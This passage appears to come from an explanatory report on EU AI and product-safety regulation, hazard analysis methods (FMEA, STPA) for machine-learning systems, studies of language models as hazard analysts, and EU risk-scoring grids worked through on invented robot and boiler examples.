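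It is less clear how far the regulation covers software. It defines a product as an "item" that consumers are meant or likely to use, without saying whether this includes an app sold on its own. The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive, by contrast, names software as a product. Manufacturers must assess the software built into a physical product and the effect of a separate app that controls it. Coverage is uncertain for standalone apps, such as a running app that sets a strenuous training plan for a beginner with a weak heart.

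The regulation does not cover pure services, such as a coach using AI to write training plans and emailing them to clients. If the coach also sends each client an elastic exercise band, the regulation covers the band but not the training plans. The regulation also does not apply to systems that only businesses are likely to use, or to harms such as discrimination that do not affect health or safety.

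### How many systems are high-risk

The best-known attempts to classify real systems come from appliedAI, a German organisation that promotes the use of AI in companies, and its sister institute. In March 2023, while the Act was still under negotiation, appliedAI's *Risk Classification of AI Systems from a Practical Perspective* examined more than 100 systems for business functions. It classified 18% as high-risk and 42% as low-risk, and the other 40% were unclear. The high-risk share of the sample could therefore have been from 18% to 58%. The unclear cases included systems for critical infrastructure, employment and law enforcement.

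These systems became the first batch in the appliedAI Institute for Europe's *Risk Classification Database* (2024), which contains 641 systems in all. The institute warns that its 2023 classifications do not reflect the exemptions for listed uses, so some systems it marked as high-risk might no longer count as such.

The appliedAI Institute for Europe's later study, *Risky Business or Safe Bets?*, applied the adopted Act to 628 German AI startups. Researchers classified each startup's highest-risk use with the help of legal experts, a language model and manual checks, but could not reach a firm conclusion for 69 startups (11%). Of the other 559, they classed 142 (25.4%) as high-risk, 147 (26.3%) as subject to transparency duties and 270 (48.3%) as low-risk. They found no prohibited uses. The high-risk share of all 628 startups would be between 23% (142) and 34% (211), depending on how many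 of the 69 unclear startups were high-risk.

The drop in unclear cases from 40% to 11% suggests that the final text is easier to apply than the drafts, although the samples and methods differ too much to be sure. The startup figures do not show what share of all AI systems is high-risk, because they count a company with one high-risk product and nine harmless ones as high-risk, and they leave out large firms and public bodies.

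### Too many systems or too few

The appliedAI Institute for Europe concludes that high-risk AI systems are more common among startups than people assume. The Commission's 2021 impact assessment had expected 5% to 15% of AI systems to be high-risk. Legislators' concern that the definition was too broad led to the 2026 amendment. A small company can face months of testing and paperwork if its harmless system is wrongly labelled high-risk. But a high percentage may reflect how many startups build tools for hiring, lending and medicine, where mistakes can do serious harm, so it does not by itself show that the rules are too broad.

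Civil society groups made the opposite complaint in September 2023, when more than a hundred organisations, including European Digital Rights, called the planned exemptions for listed uses a loophole. They objected that a developer with a commercial interest in the answer would decide whether its own system was high-risk. The rule on profiling and the duty to register address part of this objection. Registration at least lets outsiders see which systems developers have claimed are exempt. That is a good reason for legislators to have kept the duty in 2026, after the Commission had proposed dropping it.

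On the product route, the narrower definition seems less likely to exclude dangerous systems than feared, because a provider cannot avoid the dangerous-failure test by calling its system an optimiser. The requirement for an outside assessment is a more serious weakness, because it makes the classification depend on how legislators judged a type of product, often before anyone put AI in it. That is why the dangerous thermostat can avoid a full assessment. The tests for components also concentrate on safety functions and failures, so they may miss a talking toy that works as its maker intended but keeps a lonely child awake half the night.

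## Finding the hazards of a machine-learning system

The assessor begins by listing what could go wrong, whichever law requires the assessment. Nobody will score or reduce a risk missing from this list.

The example in this section is an invented warehouse robot that carries crates from the shelves to a packing area. A camera films the aisle, a neural network (the detection model) picks out people in the images, and a controller brakes when someone is in the way. Because the model sometimes misidentifies hanging plastic film as a person, a supervisor in an office can press "resume", which makes the robot treat the obstruction as harmless and creep forward. Real warehouse robots usually also have laser scanners and bumpers, which the example leaves out.

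### What assessors need to know first

Under the draft European standard on risk management, available from iTeh Standards, assessors consider the system's intended purpose, reasonably foreseeable misuse and characteristics before they identify hazards. The robot's intended purpose might be to carry crates of up to 50 kg indoors, on a level floor, among trained adults.

The draft's definition of misuse covers deliberate and accidental behaviour by every type of user. A worker might ride on the robot to avoid walking, or hang a jacket over the camera without noticing. A manager might send the robot into the loading yard in the rain. The definition also covers interaction with other systems, such as scheduling software that sends two robots down one narrow aisle.

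The people exposed include cleaners, lorry drivers and visitors as well as trained staff. Under the draft, anyone younger than 18 is in a vulnerable group, and others can be in one temporarily, for example because of a change in health. The assessor should therefore consider a 17-year-old apprentice and a worker on crutches. The worker on crutches is less able to jump aside, and is also more likely to go undetected if the training images showed few people on crutches.

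*The Risks of Machine Learning Systems* (Tan, Taeihagh and Baxter, 2022) describes characteristics that make a system riskier. One is an open environment, since a cleaning robot meets far more varied conditions in a park than in a flat. Others are the number of people affected and whether they can opt out. Warehouse staff, for example, cannot opt out of sharing the aisles with a robot. Risk also depends on whether suitable tests exist. A high score on test images means little if those images don't resemble what the camera will capture in use.

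### Failure mode and effects analysis

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) starts from the parts of a system or the steps of a process. Engineers have used it on the space shuttle and in US nuclear power plants. In the procedure described in *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2022), assessors list what each part must do and the ways it could fail, called failure modes. For each failure, they record the effect, the cause and any existing control that would reveal it. They then score severity (S), likelihood of occurrence (O) and difficulty of detection (D) from 1 to 10 and multiply the three scores to get a risk priority number.

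| Part | Failure mode and cause | Effect | S × O × D | Priority number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection model | Misses a crouching worker, because few training images show one | Robot hits the worker | 9 × 4 × 8 | 288 |
| Camera | Dust blurs the image, because nobody cleans the lens | Robot brakes too late | 8 × 5 × 4 | 160 |
| Battery | A defective cell short-circuits | Fire and toxic smoke | 9 × 2 × 7 | 126 |
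| Resume button | A contact breaks | Robot stays where it is | 2 × 3 × 1 | 6 |

These scores are invented. A high detection score must mean that a failure is hard to notice, because otherwise multiplying the scores would rank obvious failures higher. Rismani and colleagues' summary reverses this scale.

The team then chooses actions, starting with the hazard that has the highest priority number. If it retrains the model with more images of crouching workers and tests show fewer misses, the occurrence score might fall from 4 to 2. Severity would stay at 9 because a collision would be just as harmful. The priority number would then be 9 × 2 × 8 = 144, and the dusty camera would become the highest priority.

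The detection model is hard to fit into such a table. An engineer can take a gearbox apart and consider each gear, but a neural network has no separate component for recognising crouching people, so assessors have to list its possible mistakes using test results, past accidents and their imagination.

### System-theoretic process analysis

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, starts from the outcomes to avoid and examines how people and machines control one another. It assumes that many accidents in complex systems happen when components that each work correctly interact unsafely.

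The team first names the losses, such as an injured worker, and the hazards that could lead to them. STPA uses "hazard" differently from product-safety law. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) defines it as a state of the system that leads to a loss under worst-case conditions, which is closer to a hazardous situation. For example, the robot moving while someone is in its path is a hazard. Negating this hazard gives the safety constraint that the robot must not move while someone is in its path.

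Next, the team draws the control structure. The supervisor sends "stop" and "resume" commands to the robot's controller, which sends "drive" and "brake" commands to the motors and wheels. Information flows back from the camera through the detection model to the controller, and from the controller to the supervisor's screen.

The team then considers four ways each command could be unsafe. This table shows them for two of the commands.

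| How the command could be unsafe | "Brake", from the controller | "Resume", from the supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| Not given when needed | Robot drives into a worker | Robot stays parked across a fire exit |
| Given when it causes danger | Tall load topples onto someone | Robot moves while someone kneels in front of it |
| Given too early, too late or in the wrong order | Robot stops a metre too late | Robot moves before a worker has finished removing the film |
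| Stopped too soon or applied too long | Robot moves off when a worker leaves the camera's view but is still beside the wheels | Robot keeps ignoring obstructions after passing the film |

Finally, the team looks for causes, such as why a supervisor would restart a robot with someone kneeling in front of it. For human operators, *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) recommends looking at poor feedback, mistaken beliefs about how the system behaves, and errors in procedures or other outside information. Suppose the supervisor's screen shows the word "obstructed" but no picture. Of 40 stops in a typical shift, 38 are due to plastic film, and the written procedure tells supervisors to clear every stop within 30 seconds. Even a conscientious supervisor could easily restart the robot. The company could prevent this by allowing only someone standing beside the robot to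 restart it.

### What each method misses

Every part works in the restart accident. The model detects the kneeling worker, the robot stops, and the button does what its designers intended. The button's priority number in the FMEA table is only 6 because it is based on the effects of the button breaking. An FMEA of the work process might catch the problem, but only if someone listed "supervisor restarts the robot" as a step.

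The battery fire, by contrast, can start in a defective cell without anyone giving a command, so a team that diagrammed only the movement controls would miss it. An FMEA team would reach the battery by going down the parts list.

Supporters of STPA would dispute this second example. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* notes that specialists often regard STPA as covering all the causes found by older reliability methods, and more. The robot team could add fire to its list of losses and the charging system to its diagram, but someone would first have to think of the battery, which is easier with a parts list.

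Sources also disagree about how much time STPA takes. Its developers, Nancy Leveson and John Thomas, say that it takes less time than traditional methods and finds more causal scenarios, according to *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025). Yet *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) cites research that found that STPA is too slow for rapid software development and that developers often lack the expertise for it. Both claims may be right, since a method that is quick for aircraft design can still be slow for a company that updates its software every week.

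### Hazards that come from machine learning

Neither method comes with a list of the mistakes that learned systems tend to make, so assessors also use catalogues. Older software catalogues are of limited help. Tan and colleagues describe one with 64 risks, of which only two concern users and almost all the rest concern the success of the project. Their own catalogue separates first-order risks, which arise from how developers design and build a system, from second-order risks, which follow when the system interacts with the real world. They suggest that a team can safely drop a second-order risk if its system is not vulnerable to the first-order risk that leads to it. This saves work, but a team that wrongly rules out a first-order risk will also wrongly drop the second-order risks that depend on it.

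*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) adapts FMEA into an "AI-FMEA" that links each failure to its typical causes, observable signals and possible controls. The method covers data, models, software tools, people, attackers and governance. AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps, can also fail in planning and action, and groups of agents can miscommunicate.

For the warehouse robot, the main sources of trouble might look like this:

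- Gaps in training data: the images include hardly anyone in a wheelchair, so the model often fails to recognise wheelchair users.
- Shift between training and use: the developers collected their images in summer, and in winter the staff wear long dark coats.
- Confident errors: the model labels a worker in a dark coat as a shelf post with 97% confidence. A rule that slows the robot whenever confidence is low does nothing here.
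- Feedback loops: the robots save images only when they detect someone, and the company retrains the model on those images. The people it misses never enter the new training data.
- Manipulated inputs: a worker who wants a quiet aisle tapes a life-size photograph of a person to a shelf. An attacker could instead look for a pattern that hides a real person from the model.
- Over-reliance: after months in which the robot has always stopped, workers step out in front of it without looking.

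These problems can combine, so a team that assesses each one separately may underestimate them all. For example, over-reliance makes a missed detection more dangerous because the worker is no longer watching the robot.

### What practitioners thought of the two methods

In the summer of 2022, Rismani and colleagues interviewed 30 people at six companies who worked on the social and ethical risks of machine learning. Eleven were researchers, nine analysts or advisers, eight managers and two engineers. Most interviews lasted about an hour. In the second half, the interviewer introduced each method in about five minutes, using a car tyre as the example for FMEA and a new surgical technique for STPA, and then discussed it with the participant for ten minutes. Interviewers alternated the order of the methods between interviews to avoid favouring one.

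Participants strongly agreed that both methods would give their work a useful structure. Many said that teams using FMEA would also need a deep understanding of the social setting, because the method has no systematic way to consider how people and the system interact. They liked that STPA begins with the people affected and what they could lose, but worried that drawing social relationships as arrows between boxes would misrepresent them. With both methods, they found it hard to break a model into parts and wondered what to do about systems with no defined application.

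They also doubted that their employers would adopt either method. Companies reward product teams for launching products, and one manager thought companies would have to hire "an entirely new type of person". An earlier, smaller study with eight participants, cited by Rismani and colleagues, concluded that existing hazard-analysis tools could not readily support machine learning.

These were first impressions from participants who had no expertise in safety engineering and no time to comment properly on the last step of STPA. The study is therefore better evidence of obstacles to adoption than of how many hazards each method would find.

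### Applying the methods to language models

Researchers have since begun to apply STPA to language models and the products built on them. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* applies it to advanced AI systems. One constraint it derives is that safeguards and oversight must always match or exceed the deployed model's capabilities and autonomy. A company that upgrades an assistant's model without reviewing the safeguards could break this constraint even if nothing malfunctions.

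*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) applied STPA to an AI tool that writes STPA analyses. The hazards included a report emailed out despite unresolved errors and a tampered system description that steers the results. From these and similar hazards, the researchers derived eight rules for running such tools, alongside 21 rules for the analyses the tools write. When the tool analysed its own design, a pair of strong models recovered 18 of the 21 analysis rules and all eight operating rules, while a weaker pair recovered 12 analysis rules and three operating rules. The test was lenient, since a rule counted as recovered if certain wording appeared in the output.

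The 21 rules also seemed to improve the tool's behaviour. On 20 adversarial test prompts, they raised its average safety score from 1.03 to 1.85, whereas a general instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest had no significant effect.

### Language models as hazard analysts

*GUARD-D-LLM* (Narayanan and Vishwakarma, 2024) describes an earlier tool that used 30 AI agents to look for risks in planned language-model products, working from a list of 30 broad risks and 95 narrower ones. The paper reports no measurements of how well the tool worked. Other researchers have compared models' hazard analyses with those of experts.

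In November 2023, Collier, Gruss and Abrahams had ChatGPT 3.5 write failure mode and effects analyses (FMEAs) for everyday products such as hammers and window blinds (*How good are large language models at product risk assessment?*). Thirteen product-safety experts completed 24 assessments of them. They rated the lists of failure modes as good or better for completeness in 79% of assessments, but the likelihood scores as poor or fair in about 70%. Even the lists had serious gaps, and one expert noted that the analysis of a fire extinguisher left out the pressure vessel.

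That model is long obsolete, but much newer ones show the same pattern. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SAFARI*, tested nine models, including GPT-5.5, on hazard analyses that certified engineers had written for the car industry. All 3,000 cases, 1,000 of them reserved for testing, involved a car producing unintended drive force. On a scale from 0 to 1, most models scored above 0.9 for naming the people at risk, but none exceeded 0.2 for describing how the accident would unfold. For example, one answer left out that the car was going downhill and that the vehicle ahead was 33 metres away.

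The models were also poor at assigning the official risk class. The best scored 0.261 on a measure that gives rare and common classes equal weight and has a maximum of 1. A few simple rules written by the researchers scored 0.171, better than five of the 18 combinations of model and prompt. Asking the models to reason step by step made one dangerous error more common. They classed 41.0% of the cases that needed special safety requirements as needing none, up from 14.9%.

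A worksheet can look convincing and still be mostly wrong. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?*, asked four language models to carry out a hazard and operability study, in which engineers consider how conditions in a chemical plant could deviate from the design. The worksheets scored above 86% for similarity to one written by experts, but only 19% to 37% of their accident scenarios were valid. The model that wrote the most scenarios produced about 34 per worksheet, so even at the 37% rate only about 13 would have been valid.

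In *Large language models powered system safety assessment*, Kaya, Bovell and colleagues (2025) found that ChatGPT and Gemini, when used unaided for STPA, failed to consider the system as a whole and did not build on their own earlier answers.

Tetteh and colleagues' tool deals with part of this problem by using ordinary software to create a blank entry for each of the four ways every command could be unsafe. The language model must fill in each entry or explain why it does not apply. With models from five vendors, the tool produced between 45 and 183 unsafe control actions per system. The warehouse robot has four commands, so the tool would create 4 × 4 = 16 entries. But the language model also draws the control structure. If it left out the resume button, the tool would create only 12 entries, the model would fill them all, and the analysis would look complete even though it missed the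 restart accident.

Fraunhofer IKS's *From “ChatGPT, list hazards” to reliable hazard identification* describes a workflow in which engineers check an AI model's output at set points. In a small manufacturing trial, the workflow gave better results than a general-purpose model alone and took experts less time than a traditional workshop, but its list of hazards was less complete than one made by experts alone.

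### Who should write the first draft

The order in which people and models work may matter as much as the choice of model. Siddique (2026) argues in *The Competence Shadow* that engineers who start from an AI draft tend to check what it contains instead of looking for what it leaves out. They may also doubt a hazard they found themselves if the AI did not mention it.

This could cancel out the benefit. Suppose, using invented figures, that an engineer working alone finds 70% of the hazards and a language model finds 50%. If they work separately and their omissions are unrelated, together they miss 0.3 × 0.5 = 15% and find 85%. Now suppose reading the model's draft first narrows the engineer's search, so that the engineer finds only 40% of the hazards the model missed. Together they then miss 0.5 × 0.6 = 30% and find 70%, the same as the engineer alone.

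The engineer and the model will probably overlook some of the same hazards, so working separately would help less than this. Siddique's argument is also mainly theoretical. Siddique estimates, but did not measure, that engineers with an AI draft spend 60% to 70% of their effort checking it. The most relevant evidence cited is a field experiment with 758 consultants, in which AI assistance lowered performance by 19 percentage points on tasks beyond the AI's abilities. Still, it takes little effort for engineers to write their own list before asking a model what they have missed, and Siddique's analysis favours that order over reviewing an AI draft.

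### Can the list ever be complete?

A general-purpose assistant can explain a recipe, draft a contract or control other software. Its provider cannot list every use, and many hazards depend on how a system is used. In Siddique's example, an unexpected arm movement by a humanoid robot is a minor problem in a supervised factory cell but a critical one in the home of someone with dementia. Siddique also argues that nobody can verify before release that a list of potentially harmful failures is complete, because some become apparent only through accidents, often years later.

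Experts do not agree on a single correct list of hazards. Siddique expects five experienced engineers to produce five different analyses of the same system. The two reviewers in Wu and colleagues' study agreed about 90% of the time, but they had trained together and were checking existing answers about a single malfunction. They would surely have agreed less if they had been listing the hazards of a general-purpose assistant themselves.

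A provider can arguably find an AI assistant's hazards without listing every use. It can start with the possible losses, which are far fewer than the uses, and examine each type of action the assistant can take, such as giving advice, sending a message or operating a device. One entry for "operates a device based on incorrect information" covers thousands of uses. The AI Act also requires providers of high-risk systems to identify only known and reasonably foreseeable risks. A provider can narrow the task further by limiting the assistant's intended purpose, as long as its advertising stays within the same limits.

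This approach can produce a list that is complete at a general level but too vague to prevent a particular accident. Suppose the warehouse company lets an assistant handle the robot's "resume" requests. The assistant's provider might have foreseen that it could operate a device on a false belief, and made it ask for confirmation. But only the warehouse company could know that the supervisor's screen shows no picture and that people kneel in the aisles to pick up dropped crates. Whoever connects the assistant to the robot therefore needs to do a new analysis, starting from the provider's list.

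## Scoring severity and probability

Once assessors have a list of hazards, they need to judge how severe each harm would be and how likely it is. Market surveillance authorities in the EU share a method for this. The European Commission's *EU general risk assessment methodology* (2015) divides it into eight steps:

1. Define the product and find the legal requirements and standards that apply to it.
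2. Identify its hazards.
3. Identify who or what is at risk, including bystanders, animals and the environment.
4. Describe a harm scenario, usually in three to five steps, without considering probabilities yet.
5. Describe the harm that could result.
6. Rate the severity of that harm from 1 to 4.
7. Estimate the probability that the scenario will occur during the product's foreseeable lifetime.
8. Look up the risk level in a grid.

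The method was developed from guidelines for Safety Gate (formerly RAPEX), the EU's rapid alert system for dangerous products. The 2015 version extended it to professional products and to harms other than injury, such as the money passengers lose to an inaccurate taxi meter.

That document is only guidance, but national authorities have had to follow the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/3173* (2024) since 13 December 2024. They start with a scenario in which an intended user uses the product in a foreseeable way. The scenario needs at least three steps: the product has a defect or creates a dangerous situation, this causes an accident, and the accident causes harm. Authorities may divide these into at most five steps. They must use Safety Gate to report their measures against products that pose a serious risk.

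### Severity levels and the risk grid

The regulation defines four levels of severity, mainly by how far the victim can recover.

| Level | Harm to health | Other harm |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Is or could be fatal, affects reproduction or offspring, or causes more than about 10% disability | Large and irreversible in several respects |
| 3 | Normally requires a hospital stay, and impairs functioning for more than six months or permanently | Significant, and reversible only with considerable specialist effort |
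| 2 | May require a hospital visit but not usually a stay, with more or less full recovery within six months | Reversible within a certain period, with specialist help |
| 1 | Requires only first aid and is usually completely reversible | Usually reversible in a short time without specialist help |

The assessor then finds the row for the probability and the column for the severity.

| Probability over the product's lifetime | Name of the band | Severity 1 | Severity 2 | Severity 3 | Severity 4 |
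|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% or more | Very frequent | High | Serious | Serious | Serious |
| 1/10 to 50% | Frequent | Medium | Serious | Serious | Serious |
| 1/100 to 1/10 | Common | Medium | Serious | Serious | Serious |
| 1/1,000 to 1/100 | Occasional | Low | High | Serious | Serious |
| 1/10,000 to 1/1,000 | Unlikely | Low | Medium | High | Serious |
| 1/100,000 to 1/10,000 | Unusual | Low | Low | Medium | High |
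| 1/1,000,000 to 1/100,000 | Rare | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| 1/1,000,000 or less | Extremely rare | Low | Low | Low | Low |

Moving one row or column usually changes the risk level by one at most, but between severities 1 and 2 it sometimes jumps by two, from low to high or from medium to serious. *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2019/417* (2018), which contains the guidelines that preceded the current regulation, explains that the original method had five levels of severity and this one has four.

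### The hammer and the boiler

The standard teaching example is a hammer with a weak head. Someone knocks a nail into a wall, the head breaks, and a fragment blinds the user in one eye. That is a permanent loss of function, so the severity is 3. The 2018 guidelines explain each probability:

- The head breaks at some point in the hammer's life: 1/10, based on a test of the material.
- A fragment hits the user: 1/10, because the upper body takes up about a tenth of the space into which fragments can fly.
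- It hits the head: 1/3, the head's share of the upper body.
- It hits an eye: 1/20, the eyes' share of the head.

The overall probability is

1/10 × 1/10 × 1/3 × 1/20 = 1/6,000.

This probability falls in the "unlikely" band, so at severity 3 the risk is high. Only the first figure comes from a test. The rest are rough geometric estimates, but readers can see how the assessor arrived at them.

The same calculation works for the boiler with the learned combustion controller. All the following figures are invented. Suppose the probability that the controller sets a dangerous mixture during the boiler's lifetime is 1/100. Carbon monoxide then reaches an occupied room in one case out of 20, and in one of four such cases nobody gets a warning in time. The probability of poisoning is

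1/100 × 1/20 × 1/4 = 1/8,000.

Carbon monoxide can kill, so the severity is 4 and the risk is serious. The table shows what happens if only the controller's error rate changes.

| Controller sets a dangerous mixture | Probability of poisoning | Risk level |
|---|---|---|
| 1/100 | 1/8,000 | Serious |
| 1/500 | 1/40,000 | High |
| 1/2,000 | 1/160,000 | Medium |

The estimated error rate of the learned controller therefore determines the result. The risk is serious if the rate is above 1/125 and low only if it is 1/12,500 or less. Engineers can base the other two figures on long experience with flues and alarms, but they have no such experience with a new controller.

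One easy mistake is to mix up units of time. The earlier boiler calculation, which used different invented figures, gave a probability of 1/500,000 per boiler per year. On the grid, that would be a medium risk. But if the boiler lasts 15 years, the lifetime probability is about 1/33,000, which is a high risk.

The second mistake is to treat the steps as unrelated. Suppose the unfamiliar gas arrives mainly during cold spells, when people keep their windows shut and run the boiler all night. The gas might then reach a room in 1 case in 10, and half the people might get no warning. Even with the lowest error rate in the table, the probability would be 1/2,000 × 1/10 × 1/2 = 1/40,000, and the risk would be high instead of medium.

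### The worst scenario sets the level

Most products can hurt people in several ways. Authorities score each scenario separately, and the highest risk level becomes the product's level. In one of the European Commission's worked examples, a folding chair can pinch a finger as someone unfolds it, with a probability of 1/500. It can also cut off part of a finger if someone grips the seat to move the chair while sitting on it, with a probability of 1/6,000. The pinch is twelve times as likely, but its severity is 1, so its risk is low. Losing part of a finger has a severity of 3, which makes that risk high, and therefore the chair's overall risk is high.

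Another example is a plastic cover that is meant to keep small children from poking things into a wall socket but tends to come off with the plug without anyone noticing. The guidelines put the probability of a fatal shock at 27/160,000, a serious risk. For a socket with no cover, the probability is 3/80,000, less than a quarter of that. The main reason is that the assessor expects a child to play unattended half the time with the cover but only one time in a hundred without it, presumably because parents who trust the cover stop watching. A team assessing an AI safety feature could make the same comparison to check whether people's reliance on the feature adds more risk than the feature removes.

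The 2018 guidelines advise against adding up the risks from different scenarios. An assessor can invent hundreds of scenarios, so a total would depend partly on how many they thought of. Each probability band is also ten times as wide as the next, so moving a product up a level would take many scenarios of similar probability.

This reasoning suits a hammer better than a learned controller, which may fail in many slightly different ways. Suppose the boiler team finds ten unfamiliar gas blends, each with a poisoning probability of 1/160,000. An assessor who scores them separately gets ten medium risks, while one who treats them as a single scenario, in which the controller receives a blend it cannot handle, gets a probability of about 1/16,000 and a high risk. Scoring them together is better because the ten errors have the same cause and lead to the same harm.

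### Dealing with uncertainty

The European Commission's 2015 methodology distinguishes three kinds of uncertainty. The assessor may have missed a scenario, misjudged the severity or misjudged the probability. The methodology suggests marking on the grid how uncertain each result is, and illustrates this with a crop sprayer. If the sprayer's arms fold up too high, the main danger is contact with overhead power lines, whose minimum height is known, so the uncertainty is fairly low. If the nozzles spray too widely, the danger depends on the chemical, the place and the wind, so the uncertainty is high. The boiler controller is more like the faulty nozzles, because its behaviour depends on gas that nobody has tested it on.

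Assessors can also run a sensitivity analysis, which means changing an estimate to see whether the risk level changes. In the European Commission's example, decorative seeds in a candle catch fire, the fire spreads to the furniture, and people in another room die from the fumes. The probability of this scenario is 0.00675, which makes the risk serious. If the assessor lowers the chance that people inhale the fumes from 5% to 0.1%, the overall probability falls fiftyfold to 0.000135, but the risk is still serious. The boiler's rating, however, changes if the controller is only slightly better than assumed.

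It can be quicker to start at the boundary between two risk levels and ask whether the estimate could plausibly cross it. *Product Safety Risk Assessment Methodology (PRISM)* (2024), a guide from Britain's Office for Product Safety and Standards that uses the same grid, suggests this approach. For the boiler, the boundary between high and serious risk is an error rate of 1/125. If the maker's tests cannot distinguish 1/100 from 1/150, they cannot show which level applies. The 2018 guidelines recommend "reasonable worst cases" and suggest choosing the higher level when the result changes easily, so an authority would have good reason to call this boiler's risk serious.

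### When authorities presume a serious risk

In some cases an authority can skip the calculation. Under the European Commission's 2024 regulation, it presumes that the risk is serious if any of the following applies:

- The probable harm is at level 3 or 4, and users cannot reasonably protect themselves or the company has not told them adequately how to avoid the danger.
- The company that sold the product, or an online marketplace that listed it, has said that the risk is serious.
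- The company or marketplace has voluntarily recalled or withdrawn the product, or removed it from sale online.
- The product contains a chemical that EU law bans, or more of a chemical than the law allows.
- Well-documented evidence shows that a feature consistently leads to serious risk. Examples include small parts in toys for children under three and defective electrical components that can cause a shock or fire.

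The first case could apply to the boiler. A sleeping person cannot see or smell carbon monoxide, so an authority might presume a serious risk even with a controller error rate of 1/2,000, for which the grid gives a medium risk. This depends on whether "probable harm levels" means that severe harm must be likely, or only that any harm would probably be severe. The second reading would cover many products that could kill without warning, however rarely, and would leave the lower half of the severity 4 column with little purpose. Under either reading, supplying the boiler with a carbon monoxide alarm and clear instructions would strengthen the maker's position.

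OPSS tells British authorities to treat their own similar presumption as rebuttable and to check whether anything unusual about the product makes the risk less than serious.

### One boiler or a million

The grid gives the risk from a single unit. In the European Commission's example, a defective household appliance has a chance of less than one in a million of causing a fatal fire during its lifetime, which is a low risk. If companies have sold millions, deaths are almost inevitable unless someone acts. Under the 2018 guidelines, authorities should leave the number sold out of the probability and consider it when they choose what to do about the product.

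British authorities adjust the risk level for the number of units in use by looking up the grid's result in a second table. With more than 100,000 units, low becomes medium and medium becomes high. With more than a million, low becomes high and medium becomes serious. The adjustment is blunt, because a low rating for a pinched finger rises as much as a low rating for an extremely rare death. Health Canada instead rates the risk to users and the risk to the population separately, and reserves one severity level for deaths.

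Shared software adds a problem that none of these scales fully captures. Suppose there are 1.6 million of the boilers, each with a controller error rate of 1/2,000 and therefore a poisoning probability of 1/160,000. The expected number of poisonings over the boilers' lifetime is

1,600,000 × 1/160,000 = 10.

If the controllers fail independently, as worn valves do, these ten cases will probably be spread over years. After the first few, the maker can investigate and recall the remaining controllers.

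Now suppose all the controllers run the same model and fail only if one particular blend of gas enters the network, which has a 1/2,000 chance of happening during the boilers' lifetime. Most likely nobody is ever poisoned. But if the blend arrives, every controller fails at once, and the number of poisonings is

1,600,000 × 1/20 × 1/4 = 20,000.

The expected number of poisonings is still ten (20,000 × 1/2,000), and each boiler still has a medium risk. But no hospital system could cope with 20,000 poisonings in one night, and the maker would have no early cases to learn from. This is an extreme case, because a real blend would probably reach only one region.

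OPSS asks assessors whether a single incident could injure several people, but it means events like a fire in one building. An assessor of the boiler would need to report, alongside the risk level, that controllers could fail simultaneously. Shared software also means the maker may be able to correct every controller with a single update if it discovers the fault in time.

### Why makers are not supposed to use the grid

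The European Commission's 2015 methodology is explicitly for market surveillance. Manufacturers, importers and distributors should not use it to assess products they intend to sell. An authority usually starts with a particular fault and wants to know how urgently to act, whereas a manufacturer has to consider every relevant hazard and reduce the risks while it can still change the design.

*Risk assessment for market surveillance needs* (L'Abbate, 2010), a Commission discussion paper, explains the difference similarly. A maker has to show that its product is safe and meets all the requirements, while an authority needs to find only one unacceptable risk to act. Authorities also sometimes have to work with a missing, incomplete or incorrect technical file.

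A maker that used the grid as a target could stop reducing risk as soon as its product scored "medium" or "low". The 2018 guidelines warn against using them "just to avoid serious risks". Even if the boiler already scored low, the gas appliance rules would still require the maker to reduce the risk through design as far as possible, for example by adding a cheap limiter that would prevent the dangerous gas mixture altogether. A low score would not necessarily protect the maker from the authorities either. One member state told the Commission that it sends a letter about low risks and bans sales or withdraws products for medium ones.

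The official advice on scoring is not entirely consistent. The European Commission's *Risk assessment and management*, the report of a 2021 project with ten national authorities, tells businesses to assess their products with the Commission's online scoring tool, which follows the 2018 guidelines. The Commission's *Guidelines on the application of the EU general product safety legislative framework* (2025) require a maker to document every risk it identifies, whatever its level, and the measures taken against it, but their optional template has no severity levels, probabilities or grid. These guidelines also interpret the General Product Safety Regulation as covering apps and chatbots, which the regulation's text leaves unclear. They are not binding, but the maker of a standalone app would be unwise to assume that it needs no risk analysis.

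A maker can still reasonably use the grid to predict how an authority would react if a fault came to light.

### Criticism of risk matrices

A risk matrix is a grid that combines bands of severity and probability. The best-known critique is *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* by Louis Anthony Cox (2008), who showed mathematically that a matrix can rate a smaller risk higher than a larger one. Cox also argued that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. If more severe harms tend to be less likely, as they often are with consumer products, a matrix can be worse than choosing at random.

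The EU's grid has the same weakness. If one product has a 1/90 probability of breaking a user's finger and another has a 1/11,000 probability of killing the user, the grid rates the first risk as serious, since a broken finger has a severity of 2, and the second as only high. Among 990,000 users of each product, the first would break 11,000 fingers and the second would kill 90 people. Most people would surely want the authorities to deal with the second product first.

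Wide bands also group very different probabilities together. At severity 4, probabilities of 1/9,900 and 1/2 are both rated serious, although the second is almost 5,000 times the first. Probabilities of 1/9,900 and 1/10,100 are practically the same but fall into different levels.

Another criticism is that people using the same matrix reach different results. Ball and Watt (2013), in *Further Thoughts on the Utility of Risk Matrices*, had people rate hazards in public leisure activities and travel. Ratings of the same hazard varied greatly, even after long reflection. Ball and Watt traced the differences partly to the raters' beliefs and worldviews. The hazards were not product defects, so the results may not fully apply to the EU's method. But the authorities in the European Commission's 2021 project also described the choice of scenarios and probabilities as subjective. They found it especially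 hard to assess new kinds of products and hazards involving fire and explosion, radiation or chemicals. An AI-controlled gas boiler falls into at least two of these groups, since it is a new kind of product and can cause a fire or explosion.

The European Commission accepts that assessors may reach different conclusions, but argues that describing each step makes it easier to find and discuss the point of disagreement. It considers four severity levels precise enough because nobody can determine severity or probability very exactly. It also rejects any automatic link between a risk level and a particular measure. For example, an authority may act against a bottle cap that could choke a child even if death is extremely unlikely, especially if a simple design change would prevent it.

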